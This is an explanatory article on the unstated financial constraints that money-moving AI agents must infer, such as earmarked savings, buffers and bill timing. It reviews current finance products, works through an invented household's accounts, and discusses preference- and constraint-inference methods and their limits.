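# Which unstated financial constraints an AI agent must infer before moving a person's money

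## What money-moving agents do, and what one household does not tell them

A money-moving agent is software that can start a transfer, payment or repayment from a person's accounts, with or without the person's approval each time. An ordinary budgeting app, by contrast, shows people where their money went and leaves them to act on it. The standard rules of household finance are to repay the debt with the highest interest rate and to put spare cash where it earns the most. A textbook-optimal action is a transfer that these rules recommend on the assumption that all of a person's money is interchangeable.

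People mostly don't treat their money as interchangeable. They set some aside for a tax bill, or hold a sum that belongs to a sister, and after a few years they may not think to mention it to an app. An unstated constraint is a limit like this on how money can be used, which the person takes for granted and hasn't told the agent. The agent can apply textbook financial rules anyway, try to infer the limits from account records, ask the person, or leave the final decision to them.

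### Reading accounts and moving money

The finance features from OpenAI and Anthropic only read accounts. OpenAI launched its version for US subscribers on the Pro plan on 15 May 2026 and extended it to the Plus plan by 25 June, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). Free and Go users in the US now have access too, according to the current help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*. The feature connects to accounts through Plaid, a company that passes bank data to apps with the customer's permission and covers more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can read balances, transactions, investments and debts. It cannot see full account numbers, and through this feature it cannot move money, pay bills, make trades or change account settings.

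OpenAI warns users that, even when the connection works, a bank may share a balance but not the full transaction history, the interest rate on a debt or the date a payment is due. So the software might find a card balance of $1,500 without the interest rate needed to work out what the debt costs. Users can fill some gaps by telling ChatGPT facts to remember, such as the minimum they want to keep in their checking account.

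Software that can only read accounts can still lead someone into a bad transfer. OpenAI's launch post includes a sample conversation in which a user with connected accounts asks for help saving a bit more. ChatGPT reviews about three months of spending, suggests caps on dining and shopping, and recommends an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings. It never asks what the user's cash already has to cover. The user would have to set up that transfer by hand, which gives them a chance to remember the insurance bill. A money-moving agent could act on the same reasoning, and whether the user still had that chance would depend on how the agent handles approval.

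OpenAI's read-only limit applies only to the Finances feature and its data connections. Other companies' apps inside ChatGPT can support transactions such as trades, under their own confirmation steps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a digital wallet, launched on 13 November 2026, that lets ChatGPT's agents pay by card without access to the card details, with a security check for every purchase. It is open first to US Pro subscribers. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) explains that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Wallet makes ChatGPT's purchasing agents money-moving agents in the sense used here, though paying a shop by card is very different from rearranging someone's savings.

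Anthropic released its equivalent in early November. Claude analyses up to two years of transactions over a read-only connection and cannot move or invest money, according to Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026). Among consumers who use AI to manage money, only 4% use Claude, compared with 15% who use ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026).

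Cleo, a London company that makes a budgeting assistant of the same name, went further in February 2026 with Autopilot. According to Cleo's *Introducing Autopilot*, the software analyzes years of a user's transactions to identify income, regular bills and spending habits, then draws up a plan covering three to six months. Each day it produces a "safe-to-spend" figure based on predicted expenses and coming income, and suggests ways to get back on track. At launch, Autopilot could act on suggestions by moving money into savings, offering a cash advance to prevent an overdraft, and setting a spending limit at a particular shop.

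Cleo's descriptions of Autopilot are inconsistent about how much of this happens without the user. In its press release, Cleo (2026) promised that Autopilot would handle "previously approved decisions automatically", but also wrote that Cleo recommends actions today and will execute them "tomorrow". In the longer product description, the user confirms an action before the software carries it out, which is probably closer to how the launch version worked. That version supported only one goal, spending less than one earns, with debt repayment and emergency funds to follow during 2026. Cleo's help page, *What is Autopilot?*, still directs users to a waitlist.

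In one of Cleo's examples, a user gets an unexpected medical bill in the middle of the month. Autopilot classifies the payment as essential and non-recurring, lowers its projection of the month-end balance, and calculates a new safe-to-spend figure. That is sensible, but the recalculation starts only once the transaction exists. If the user had known about the bill for weeks and set money aside for it, Autopilot would have had no transaction to classify until then, and the money would have looked spare.

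The oldest and most fully automatic of these designs is an agent that Bud Financial (2024), which sells transaction-data software to banks, announced in September of that year. It moves money between a customer's accounts continuously and on its own. According to Piotrowski's *Our agentic banking consumer agent explained*, the agent can do nothing, move money from savings to the current account, or move money from the current account to savings. Bud trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulated setting and adjusts its strategy to get a higher score. Interest on savings raised the score, while a missed bill or an overdraft lowered it. The customer can watch the transfers, reverse them or stop the agent, and a bank may let customers set an amount of cash that must always stay available.

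Bud's published gains come from a one-year simulation of 1,000 accounts at one US bank. More than 27% of customers would have gained at least $500. The median net benefit was $135 for low earners, $157 for middle earners and $381 for high earners. Low earners would also have avoided an average of $460 in overdraft fees. That average is more than three times their median benefit, so a minority with very large fees probably accounts for much of it. The bigger limitation is that the simulation scored only interest and fees, because those are what account data contains. If a customer had been saving for a funeral or a flight home and found the cash in the wrong account on the day they needed it, the agent's score would not change unless a bill bounced or the balance fell below zero.

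Some products sit between advising and acting. Rocket Money's agent Rowan texts customers when it spots a possible saving, such as a subscription they could cancel, and then acts on it, according to PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026). More ambitious uses are still mostly hypothetical, partly because major US banks have begun to block outside agents. *Will AI agents like Muse mean the end of personal finance?* (The Investor, 2026) discusses the possibility of telling an agent to gather all the loose cash from old bank accounts and put it somewhere lucrative. The potential gain is real, since the article cites an estimate that £327 billion sits in accounts paying less than 1.5%, but nobody knows how much of that money is idle and how much is set aside for a purpose.

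Many people seem willing to let AI handle at least their routine transactions. In a survey that Cleo published with the Autopilot launch, 52% of Americans were open to AI automatically moving money to avoid overdrafts, and 48% to AI managing routine bill payments. Cleo sells this service, so the figures deserve some caution. Barrett and Olinger (2026), in *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks*, report that experts are calling for safeguards, limits and oversight as agents gain the power to move money.

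### Some terms, and three ways to read the same accounts

Liquidity is how quickly and cheaply a person can use money for a payment. Cash in a current account (a checking account in the US) is about as liquid as money gets. Savings at the same bank are nearly as liquid, provided the transfer clears in time. Money used to repay a credit card is much less liquid, because getting it back means borrowing again on terms the lender controls.

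An overdraft is a bank balance below zero, and banks usually charge a fee or interest for it. People guard against overdrafts with a buffer, which is cash they keep within reach for a liquidity shock, meaning an unexpected bill or income that comes late or not at all. A sweep automatically moves cash that looks idle into an account that pays more. It can move the buffer too, because a buffer looks idle nearly all the time.

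A mental account is money that a person treats as separate and reserves for one kind of use, called its earmark, such as holidays or the car. The money may have its own bank account, or it may be a share of a larger balance that the person separates only in their head. Mental accounts help explain what economists call co-holding, the seemingly odd habit of keeping savings at a low interest rate while owing expensive debt that the savings could repay.

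Someone who co-holds savings and debt may be making a mistake because they have never compared the two interest rates. Once they do, they will be glad to have the debt paid off. Or they may prefer to keep the savings even though they know what it costs them, but would give up the savings for a large enough gain. A constraint, such as having to pay an insurer $620 on a given day, remains even after the person has seen the rates and been offered any reasonable gain.

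An agent should correct a mistake, calculate what a preference costs, and work within a constraint. It often cannot tell from the accounts alone which of the three it is dealing with, because the balances are the same in each case.

### One household, from 20 June

An invented household has $1,900 in its current account on the evening of 20 June, and $1,500 in a savings account labelled "car" that pays 4% a year. It owes $1,500 on a credit card at 24%. From 21 June it spends $30 a day. Rent of $1,400 leaves the current account on the morning of 1 July, and pay arrives on 3 July. A car insurance premium of $620 is due on 9 July. The household plans to pay it from the "car" savings, but nobody has told the agent about that plan.

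The obvious textbook move is to clear the card. Repaying the $1,500 from savings saves $360 a year in card interest and gives up $60 a year in savings interest, for a net gain of $300:

$1,500 × (0.24 − 0.04) = $300

The return is certain, so the household bears no investment risk. Many human advisers would also recommend it if they knew only the balances and the rates.

It also empties the account the household was going to use to pay the insurer. By 9 July, nineteen days later, the household has gained $15.62 of its $300 and owes a $620 premium that it no longer has the savings to pay. It may be able to put the premium on the card it has just paid off. If so, the textbook advice still works out fairly well, since the household then owes $620 at 24% instead of $1,500. But the insurer may not take cards, or the lender may have cut the credit limit. The household could also use its July pay,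 if that isn't already needed for rent and food, but if none of these options works, the car will be uninsured.

If the agent had known one more fact, it could have done nearly as well at no risk by repaying $880 and leaving $620 where it was. Repaying the $880 gains $176 a year, and holding back the rest until 9 July costs $6.45 in interest. The label "car" is a hint, but it would fit a repair fund or the deposit on a replacement car just as well, and an agent that guessed it meant "a new car, some day" could reasonably clear the whole debt.

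The other textbook move concerns the current account. On 20 June it holds $1,900 and earns nothing, so the agent sweeps $500 into savings, to stay there until payday. Thirteen days at 4% earns 71 cents:

$500 × 0.04 × 13/365 = $0.71

| Current account | No sweep | $500 swept on 20 June |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June, evening | $1,900 | $1,400 |
| 30 June, after ten days' spending | $1,600 | $1,100 |
| 1 July, just after rent | $200 | −$300 |
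| 2 July, evening | $140 | −$360 |

Without the sweep, the household reaches payday with a little money left. After the sweep, it is $300 overdrawn as soon as the rent is paid, and $360 overdrawn by the evening before payday. A one-dollar bank fee would turn the gain into a loss. The bank might also refuse the rent payment, and the household would then have to resolve the unpaid rent with its landlord.

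This second error is easier to prevent, because rent goes out every month. An agent that had picked up the pattern could bring the $500 back on 30 June and still keep 55 cents. Bud's agent can do this, and its training penalised overdrafts. The error is also easier to repair, because the household still owns the swept money and can transfer it back, which it can't do with a card repayment. The repayment gains much more but is harder to undo. The household knew the fact that would have changed it, but hadn't told the agent.

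The example includes most of the kinds of constraint an agent can miss. One is purpose, since the savings are meant for the insurance premium. Another is timing, since the $500 was spare for most of the month but not between 1 July and 3 July. A third is the need for a buffer. Even without a sweep, the household has $140 left just before payday, so if its pay came a week late, the current account would fall below zero on 7 July and the "car" money would have to cover groceries. The last kind covers other people's claims and formal restrictions. A partner may have paid in half of that $1,500 and expect a say in where it goes, or the terms of an account or a court order may forbid a transfer that the balance would easily cover.

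## The case for acting on textbook rules

The simplest way for an agent to handle unstated constraints is to assume there are none and make the textbook-optimal transfer, though this looks reckless when the savings turn out to be set aside for insurance. Many people who lose money by not making such a transfer may have no hidden reason for it, and the losses recur every year. Someone who has never thought about the problem won't have an explanation to give.

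### Four rules

The first rule is to pay at least the minimum on every debt, on time. A missed payment usually brings a late fee and can damage the borrower's credit record, which makes later borrowing more expensive. The fee is often large compared with the interest. On a $500 balance at 24%, a $30 late fee equals three months' interest.

Any money left for repayments should then go to the debt with the highest interest rate, and to the next highest once that debt is gone. Whatever the balances, a dollar repaid saves 24 cents a year on a 24% card and 12 cents on a 12% loan. *Popular Personal Financial Advice versus the Professors* (Choi, 2022) calls this a very basic principle for economists but allows exceptions for people who may default. Bankruptcy may wipe out a high-rate debt more easily than a low-rate one, and a lender can seize the car that secures a lower-rate loan. Someone close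 to default may therefore be right to pay a 7% car loan before a 24% card, and an agent may not be able to tell from the balances alone how close they are.

The third rule is to keep no more idle cash than needed. In June 2025 the national rates in the US were 0.07% on interest-bearing checking accounts and 0.38% on savings accounts, while the best online savings accounts paid more than 4%, according to McKinsey's *The end of inertia*. At those rates, a person who leaves $2,000 in checking for a year gives up about $79. If the same person owes money on a card at 24%, repaying the card is better still. But an agent can't apply this rule without estimating how much cash the person needs, which depends partly on the unstated constraints.

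Finally, a worker should take any pension match the employer offers. Many US employers add to what their staff pay into a 401(k), a workplace retirement account. If the employer adds 50 cents per dollar, $100 becomes $150 at once, while a card charging 24% would take nearly two years to add $50 in interest to a $100 balance. So the match should often come before extra card repayments, even though it is last in this list. But the worker can't easily get the money back before retirement. Contributions also normally come straight out of pay, so an agent with access only to bank accounts could recommend contributing but couldn't set it up.

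### Repaying by balance instead of by rate

Some of the best evidence that people break these rules out of habit comes from credit cards. *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?* (Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues, 2019) examined how borrowers divided repayments between their cards, using data that linked all of a person's cards. The cards were British, according to a follow-up, *How Do Americans Repay Their Debt?* (Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues, 2019).

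The data covered 1.4 million people over two years, according to *How do individuals repay their debt?* (2019), a summary by the University of Nottingham department where two of the researchers worked. To minimize interest, people with two cards should have put 97.1% of their excess payments (anything above the minimums) on the card with the higher rate. They put 51.5% there, even though the two rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points.

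Borrowers tended instead to split their repayments in proportion to their balances. Suppose someone owes £3,000 on one card and £1,000 on another, the smaller debt has the higher rate, and the minimum payments are £60 and £20. With £400 to spend, a proportional split puts £300 towards the larger debt and £100 towards the smaller. The cheapest split is £60 and £340. The proportional split therefore sends £240 to the wrong card, which costs about £15 for each year it stays there, given the study's average gap in rates. Even £1,000 on the wrong card would cost only £63 a year, so for most people the loss is steady but not disastrous.

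People who misdirect repayments seem much more likely to be following a rule of thumb than deciding that £15 isn't worth the effort. If effort were the obstacle, they should do better when there is more to gain, but Gathergood and colleagues found that the share of misdirected money didn't depend on the stakes. Balance matching accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in repayments, and the same people kept doing it over time.

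Hidden constraints don't easily explain this behaviour either. Whichever card the payment goes to, the borrower has the same cash left for rent and owes the same total that day, so an upcoming bill or the need for a buffer gives no reason to prefer the card with the lower interest rate. Other reasons are possible, such as keeping room under one card's credit limit for a planned purchase, but they would have to apply to a great many people and happen to produce a split that tracks the balances. An agent that redirected these payments to the card with the higher rate would rarely do harm.

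The way people divide payments between two cards is clearly a mistake, but it doesn't show that they are also mistaken to keep savings instead of repaying a card. Repaying a card from savings leaves a person with less cash, while dividing the same payment differently does not.

### Idle deposits and JPMorgan's Smart Cash

JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold roughly $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to a Financial Times figure cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). These deposits make up 16% of the three banks' liabilities, and paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, close to half of the banks' combined annual earnings, according to Albu (2026) in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents threaten bank profits* reports a similar Reuters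 calculation, that raising the average rate on the $3.8 trillion in US savings accounts from about 1.9% to 4% would cost $79 billion a year.

McKinsey, a consultancy that advises banks, attributes much of this to inertia. Most customers don't notice the rate they get, or they lack the time and tools to improve it, and banks profit from the difference. Customers move their money when it's easy enough. The Chinese money-market fund Yu'e Bao opened in 2013, and by 2017 users had shifted $268 billion of idle cash into it. An agent could sweep everyone's spare cash in the same way.

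But the $1.6 trillion includes any of next week's rent that is sitting in those accounts. If the total also includes company accounts, as banks' figures for non-interest deposits usually do, the household share is smaller still. Typical balances are also modest. Banking Dive reports that the average customer of Citizens, a regional bank, has about $3,500 in their everyday checking account, and that the median consumer deposit balance at Truist is about $1,500. At 4%, moving the whole $1,500 for a year would earn $60 and leave nothing in the account for payments.

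Bank executives have reasons to play down the threat from agents, and they use such figures to do it. Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, told investors that people don't try to invest an extra $1,000 to earn another 0.2%. That would earn them $2 a year, but moving $1,000 from a checking account to an online savings account with one of the best rates would earn closer to $39. Gunjan Kedia of U.S. Bank went further and rejected the idea that customers are "sleepy".

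JPMorgan is nonetheless building its own sweep, Smart Cash, which will automatically move money from a checking account to higher-yielding brokerage products and back, so that clients earn more while still covering their daily spending. McDonald (2026) reported the plan in April in *JPMorgan intends to make money movement easier in 2026*, and Crane Data (2026) quotes the shareholder letter in which chief executive Jamie Dimon described it. Dimon writes that "eventually" AI will let clients predict their cash needs and anticipate upcoming bills, and will do their budgeting for them.

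So the bank's promise about bills comes at a later stage than the sweep. Until the bank delivers it, the client or some simpler rule has to determine how much cash stays in checking. Dimon said on an earnings call that people today have in mind a number of days' worth of money to keep in checking and invest the rest. Account holders have often never written that number down.

On the same call, JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, described Smart Cash as an experiment, not quite live, for a very small group of clients who already have investments. Those clients are probably not the ones who lose the most through inattention. Banking Dive reports that the bank has since been testing a beta version. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan also bars outside agents from moving its customers' money. The bank cites "rogue agents", which are a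 real concern, but the ban also means that automatic sweeps from its checking accounts will tend to go into its own brokerage products.

### Economists and bestsellers disagree

An instruction to follow the textbook doesn't specify which textbook. Choi, an economist at Yale, compared standard economic models with the advice in the 50 most popular personal finance books on the website Goodreads, 47 of which covered his topics. The books and the models differ on several decisions that an agent might carry out.

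| Decision | Standard economic advice | Popular books |
|---|---|---|
| Which debt to repay first | The one with the highest rate | Ten favour the highest rate and ten don't |
| Whether to keep savings while owing card debt | No | Fourteen endorse it |
| Whether to divide savings by purpose | No, all wealth is interchangeable | Seventeen recommend it |
| How much to save | Little or nothing when young, more in midlife | Usually 10–15% of income at any age |
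| Whether to repay a mortgage early | Little guidance | Eleven in favour, one against, five undecided |

The disagreement over debt is the sharpest. Nine of the books recommend a version of the "debt snowball", which means clearing the smallest balance first whatever its interest rate. Its best-known advocate, the radio host Dave Ramsey, argues that people give up without quick wins. Someone who uses $500 to clear a debt at 12% instead of reducing a larger debt at 24% pays an extra $60 in interest over a year. That may be worth paying if the person would otherwise abandon the plan.

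An agent would also have to take sides on saving. An automatic monthly transfer into savings, like the one ChatGPT proposed in OpenAI's sample conversation, fits the popular rule of saving steadily. But standard lifecycle theory could imply that a 25-year-old who can expect to earn much more later should save nothing this year. Even the pension match involves a choice. Eleven books recommend contributing enough to get the full match, but only three put contributions ahead of an emergency fund, and many of the others don't discuss the trade-off.

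Choi sees two strengths in popular advice. Ordinary people can work out what to do, and the advice allows for limited willpower. Supporters of the economists' rules could answer that agents make both less important, since software can calculate the cheapest repayment plan instantly and automatic payments go out whether or not the person feels motivated. That is a good answer for repayments, but the person still does the spending. Ramsey stopped telling people to put all their money toward their debts because an emergency would force them to borrow again, and they would then abandon the plan. An agent that empties someone's savings could cause the same problem.

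### What the agent has to assume

To act on these rules without asking, an agent has to assume that hidden constraints are rare enough, or cheap enough to violate, for the gains to outweigh the damage. Let G be the gain from a transfer if the money was free to move, H the net loss if it wasn't, and p the probability that it wasn't. The transfer is worth making on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × H, or equivalently p < G / (G + H)

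Paying off the example household's card gained $300 over a year. If doing so despite a hidden constraint would lose $1,200, the break-even probability is 300/1,500, or 20%, so the agent comes out ahead on average unless more than one household in five has such a constraint. The thirteen-day sweep gained 71 cents. If an error there costs a $35 overdraft fee, the break-even probability is about 2%. Acting on textbook rules can therefore be worthwhile when the debt is expensive, even if hidden constraints are fairly common, but those constraints must be rare when the gain is only a few days' interest.

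The relevant p is also higher than it might seem, because an agent acts where accounts look inefficient, and people with a reason to keep money apart are likely to be overrepresented among the holders of such accounts. Some losses don't fit the formula. If half the savings belong to someone else, a $300 gain for the account holder doesn't compensate the other owner.

Defenders of textbook rules reply that doing nothing also costs money. If the household's savings aren't needed for anything else, leaving the card unpaid wastes $300 a year, which after four years equals the $1,200 loss assumed for a wrong transfer. Customers complain about a bounced rent payment but not about four years of unnecessary interest, so a company that judges its agent by complaints will make it too cautious.

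That cost falls mostly on people who never act. Someone who compares rates and reads every notification can approve a good suggestion, or has already moved the money. Someone who ignores notifications keeps paying 24% for as long as the agent waits for an answer. The low earners in Bud's simulation avoided overdraft fees because the software moved money without waiting for them. This is a strong argument for acting by default, but it also means mistakes could do more harm, because people who never look at their accounts are probably the least likely to notice a bad transfer in time to reverse it.

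## The case for reading constraints from account records

To weigh a transfer, an agent needs a figure for p, the probability that the money isn't free to move. A single figure would be wrong for many households, but an agent could estimate p for each one from its account records. People who reserve money for a purpose usually act accordingly, even if they never tell an app about it. They leave the money alone when they could have spent it on something else, or they spend it on what it was for and then build it up again. Reading the records also takes none of the person's time, so it works for people who ignore notifications.

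Two related machine learning methods make this kind of inference. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Inverse constraint learning takes the goal as known and infers what the person avoids even though it would help achieve that goal.

### Inferring what a person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning works back from choices to a reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. To do that, it needs an assumption about how wants turn into choices. The usual one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but sometimes slip:

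P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Here s is the person's situation, and Q(s, a) is the total reward they can expect if they take action a and continue from there. The sum is over every action available to them. β measures how reliably they pick the best action. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always pick the best one. The algorithm searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely.

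According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists reached the same formula in a different way. The economists assume that people always choose what is best for them, and that their choices look random only because an observer can't see all their reasons, including unstated constraints. Rawat and Rust also describe a Google Maps project that used the method to learn travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved its route recommendations by 16–24%.

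Paying off the example household's card from savings would gain it $300 a year, or $25 a month. Suppose β is 0.1 per dollar. A household that cared only about interest would then leave the savings alone in any one month with probability 1/(1 + e^2.5), or about 8%. The chance of doing so twelve months in a row is less than one in a trillion. The algorithm would therefore estimate that keeping the savings is worth more than $25 a month to the household.

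That may be true, but a household that has never compared the two interest rates would leave the same record. The formula treats each month's error as independent, even though an inattentive household can repeat the same error for years. So an agent using this method would tend to mistake neglect for a strong preference.

### Untouched savings as evidence

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, showed that software can learn something about a person's preferences from a single snapshot of their environment. In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still intact after Alice has been moving around the room, which is unlikely unless she took care not to break it, so the robot can infer that it should go around the vase.

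The algorithm considers every past that could have led to the present state, s₀, and adds up their probabilities:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past ending in s₀ | θ)

θ stands for a possible set of preferences, and the algorithm picks the θ that makes the present state most likely. It again assumes that Alice is noisily rational. The household's $1,500 in savings is much like the vase. Paying off its $1,500 card debt was the obvious way to save interest and would have used up the savings, but the household still has them.

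In small simulated rooms, the robot avoided the vase. It also learned to put a new battery in a toy train, because one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. But it broke the vase when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because her behaviour then gave no evidence about it. For the same reason, if the household ran up its card debt only last week, an agent can infer almost nothing from its untouched savings.

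Shah and colleagues also found that the longer the vase stays unbroken, the stronger the evidence that Alice cares about it. This carries over to money only if the person was making choices during that time. A savings account can sit untouched for three years because its owner forgot about it. Unlike an agent reading bank data, the robot also knew in advance how its world worked. Salaries, direct debits and interest change a balance without any new decision, and the agent would have to separate them from the transfers a person chose to make.

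### Inferring what a person won't do

Some limits don't have a price. A reward function can represent an insurance premium as a strong liking for savings, but then a large enough interest saving would always outweigh it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat the limit as a set of forbidden actions, C. The probability of a course of action ξ is

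P(ξ | C) = exp(β × R(ξ)) / Z(C) if C allows ξ, and 0 if it doesn't

R(ξ) is the known reward, such as interest saved, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β × R) over everything C allows. Forbidding a high-reward option makes Z(C) smaller, which makes the remaining options more likely. The algorithm searches for the constraint that rules out the most probable courses of action without ruling out anything the person did.

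The table applies this to the household, with invented probabilities in the second column.

| What the household could do | No constraint | It must keep some savings | It can't use savings for the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the card from savings | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Repay part of the debt from savings | 15% | 75% | 0% |
| Leave the savings alone | 5% | 25% | 100% |

The household left its savings alone, so the constraint in the last column fits best. But the strictest constraint consistent with the record will always fit best, and the strictest of all forbids everything the person hasn't yet done. Scobee and Sastry address this by building the constraint from simple pieces and stopping when another piece barely improves the fit. They also suggest choosing from a list of plausible constraints, which would work well for household finances.

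The researchers tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm had already learned, from people crossing the empty floor, that walkers like short routes. It detected the obstacle, but it missed some of the blocked squares and wrongly marked three clear ones as blocked. In a simulation, false alarms became more common when the algorithm had fewer examples to learn from, and a household that makes one or two large savings decisions a year provides few examples.

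The method also requires that nobody in the records ever broke the constraint. If the household once borrowed $40 from the "car" savings for groceries, the algorithm would rule out any earmark on those savings, though most people would see the withdrawal as an exception. Nor can the method detect a constraint that forbids something the person never wanted to do. In the simulated grid, the algorithm missed a ban on one diagonal move because nobody heading for the goal would have made it. Similarly, an account holder may never have wanted to make a transfer that a court order forbids, but an agent looking for a better interest rate might make it.

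So the first method would explain a person's savings by a preference that they would give up for a large enough gain, while the second would explain the same savings by a limit. Both methods assume that the person is noisily rational, and the second also assumes that the goal is known and that the person never breaks the limit. Neither method represents persistent mistakes well.

### Newer methods

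Researchers have since relaxed several of these assumptions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) allows for uncertain outcomes and estimates a person's risk tolerance along with their constraints. Risk tolerance matters for money because a cautious person may keep cash with no particular bill in mind. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) handles several constraints of different types at once, and *ILCL* (2025) handles constraints that depend on time.

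Getting enough data remains a problem because existing methods may need many examples, according to *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), which proposes a way to choose more informative ones. Its algorithm learns only from examples that satisfy the constraint. An agent would need that feature, since a household shouldn't have to miss a rent payment to train it. The tests used simulated vehicles and a robot arm, which can repeat a task as often as the researchers like.

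People also change how they handle money as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person whose choices improve until, on average, they do almost as well as the best option. An observer can learn which option is best for that person, but no algorithm is guaranteed to learn how much better it is than the others. An agent might therefore learn that the household prefers to keep its savings without learning whether it would give them up for $300. To recover the strength of a preference, the researchers must make the stronger assumption that the person's choices settle into the noisily rational formula.

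*Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) is the closest of these works to household money. It tries to infer an investment client's attitudes from how they invest and spend, and cites an earlier finding that, when nothing is uncertain, infinitely many sets of preferences produce the same pattern of spending. Missing information makes this worse. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, notes that when a model leaves out part of a person's situation, the preferences it learns can include the effects of that person's beliefs and constraints. An agent that doesn't know about the insurance premium might conclude that the household likes having savings.

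### Estimating whether the "car" savings have an earmark

An agent can use this evidence without a full reward function. It can start with a rough probability that the savings are earmarked and update it with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the savings are earmarked than if they aren't.

Suppose that 30% of savings accounts labelled "car", in households like this one, have an earmark that rules out using them for the card. The other 70% belong to people who are merely inattentive. The agent sees that the household has left the savings untouched while paying card interest. The probability of that is 0.9 if there is an earmark and 0.6 if the household is inattentive:

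P(earmark) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%

The estimate barely rises, because inattentive people mostly leave their savings alone too. Then the agent finds that last year the household took money out for a car repair and paid it back over the next few months. If that pattern is ten times likelier under an earmark, the odds rise from 0.27 : 0.42 to 2.7 : 0.42:

P(earmark) = 2.7 / (2.7 + 0.42) ≈ 87%

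A single withdrawal and refill is much stronger evidence than a long period of inactivity, because someone had to decide to move the money. Counting every untouched month as independent evidence would be a serious error, since a person who wasn't paying attention in January probably wasn't in February either. Twelve updates at a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.6 would raise the estimate from 30% to 98%.

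The cost of an error determines whether the update changes what the agent should do. With a $300 gain and a $1,200 loss, the break-even probability was 20%, so the agent should leave the savings alone even at the starting estimate of 30%. If the household could put its insurance premium on the newly cleared card, the loss might be only $300. The break-even probability would then be 50%, so the agent should clear the card at 39% but not at 87%.

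The 87% is only the probability that the money is earmarked for something. A repair last year is evidence of a repair fund, but not of a $620 premium due on 9 July. An agent that trusted the estimate would probably leave the whole $1,500 in place, when the best move was to repay $880. It would avoid the worst outcome but miss most of the available gain.

### The Armstrong and Mindermann result

The weakest number in that calculation is 0.6, the probability that an inattentive household leaves its savings alone. It describes how people make mistakes, and we can't estimate it from account records alone. If that probability is 0.9 instead, the untouched balance is no evidence and the estimate stays at 30%.

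This is a case of a general result from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. More data can't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever an agent then does on the person's behalf, its loss will be at least half the largest loss possible under at least one possible reward function.

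The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and acts out of pure habit.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they did, for its own sake.
- The person wants to avoid everything they did and reliably chooses the worst option.

Every sensible explanation of a household's payments also has an opposite that predicts the same payments. If a household always pays its card minimum on time, the sensible explanation is that it dislikes late fees and is good at avoiding them, but the records fit equally well if it wants late fees and is very bad at incurring them. The second explanation takes hardly any longer to write down, because it only reverses the signs of the reward function and the planner.

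The true explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, since it has to include all the particular ways people misjudge things. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this only informally, but the mirror-image explanation is enough to show that simplicity can't identify what a person wants, and the proof that any reward function fits a person's behavior doesn't depend on simplicity.

The result matters more for two ordinary explanations of the "car" savings than for the implausible idea that a household loves late fees. Either the household wants to keep the money for a bill and is managing well, or it wants to pay less interest and hasn't noticed that it could. Account records may fit both explanations equally well, but the right transfer differs between them.

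### Assumptions that can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. Software needs such assumptions too. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), methods must either assume a model of how people behave or learn one from data.

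In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much assumptions help an algorithm learn a person's goals. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, and had the algorithm learn the bias and the goals together. When it initially assumed that the person was close to rational, the algorithm learned the goals well enough to earn 86.4% of the possible reward on average. Without that starting assumption, it earned 2.6%. Another version, which first learned how the person erred from tasks where the goal was known, earned 89.5%.

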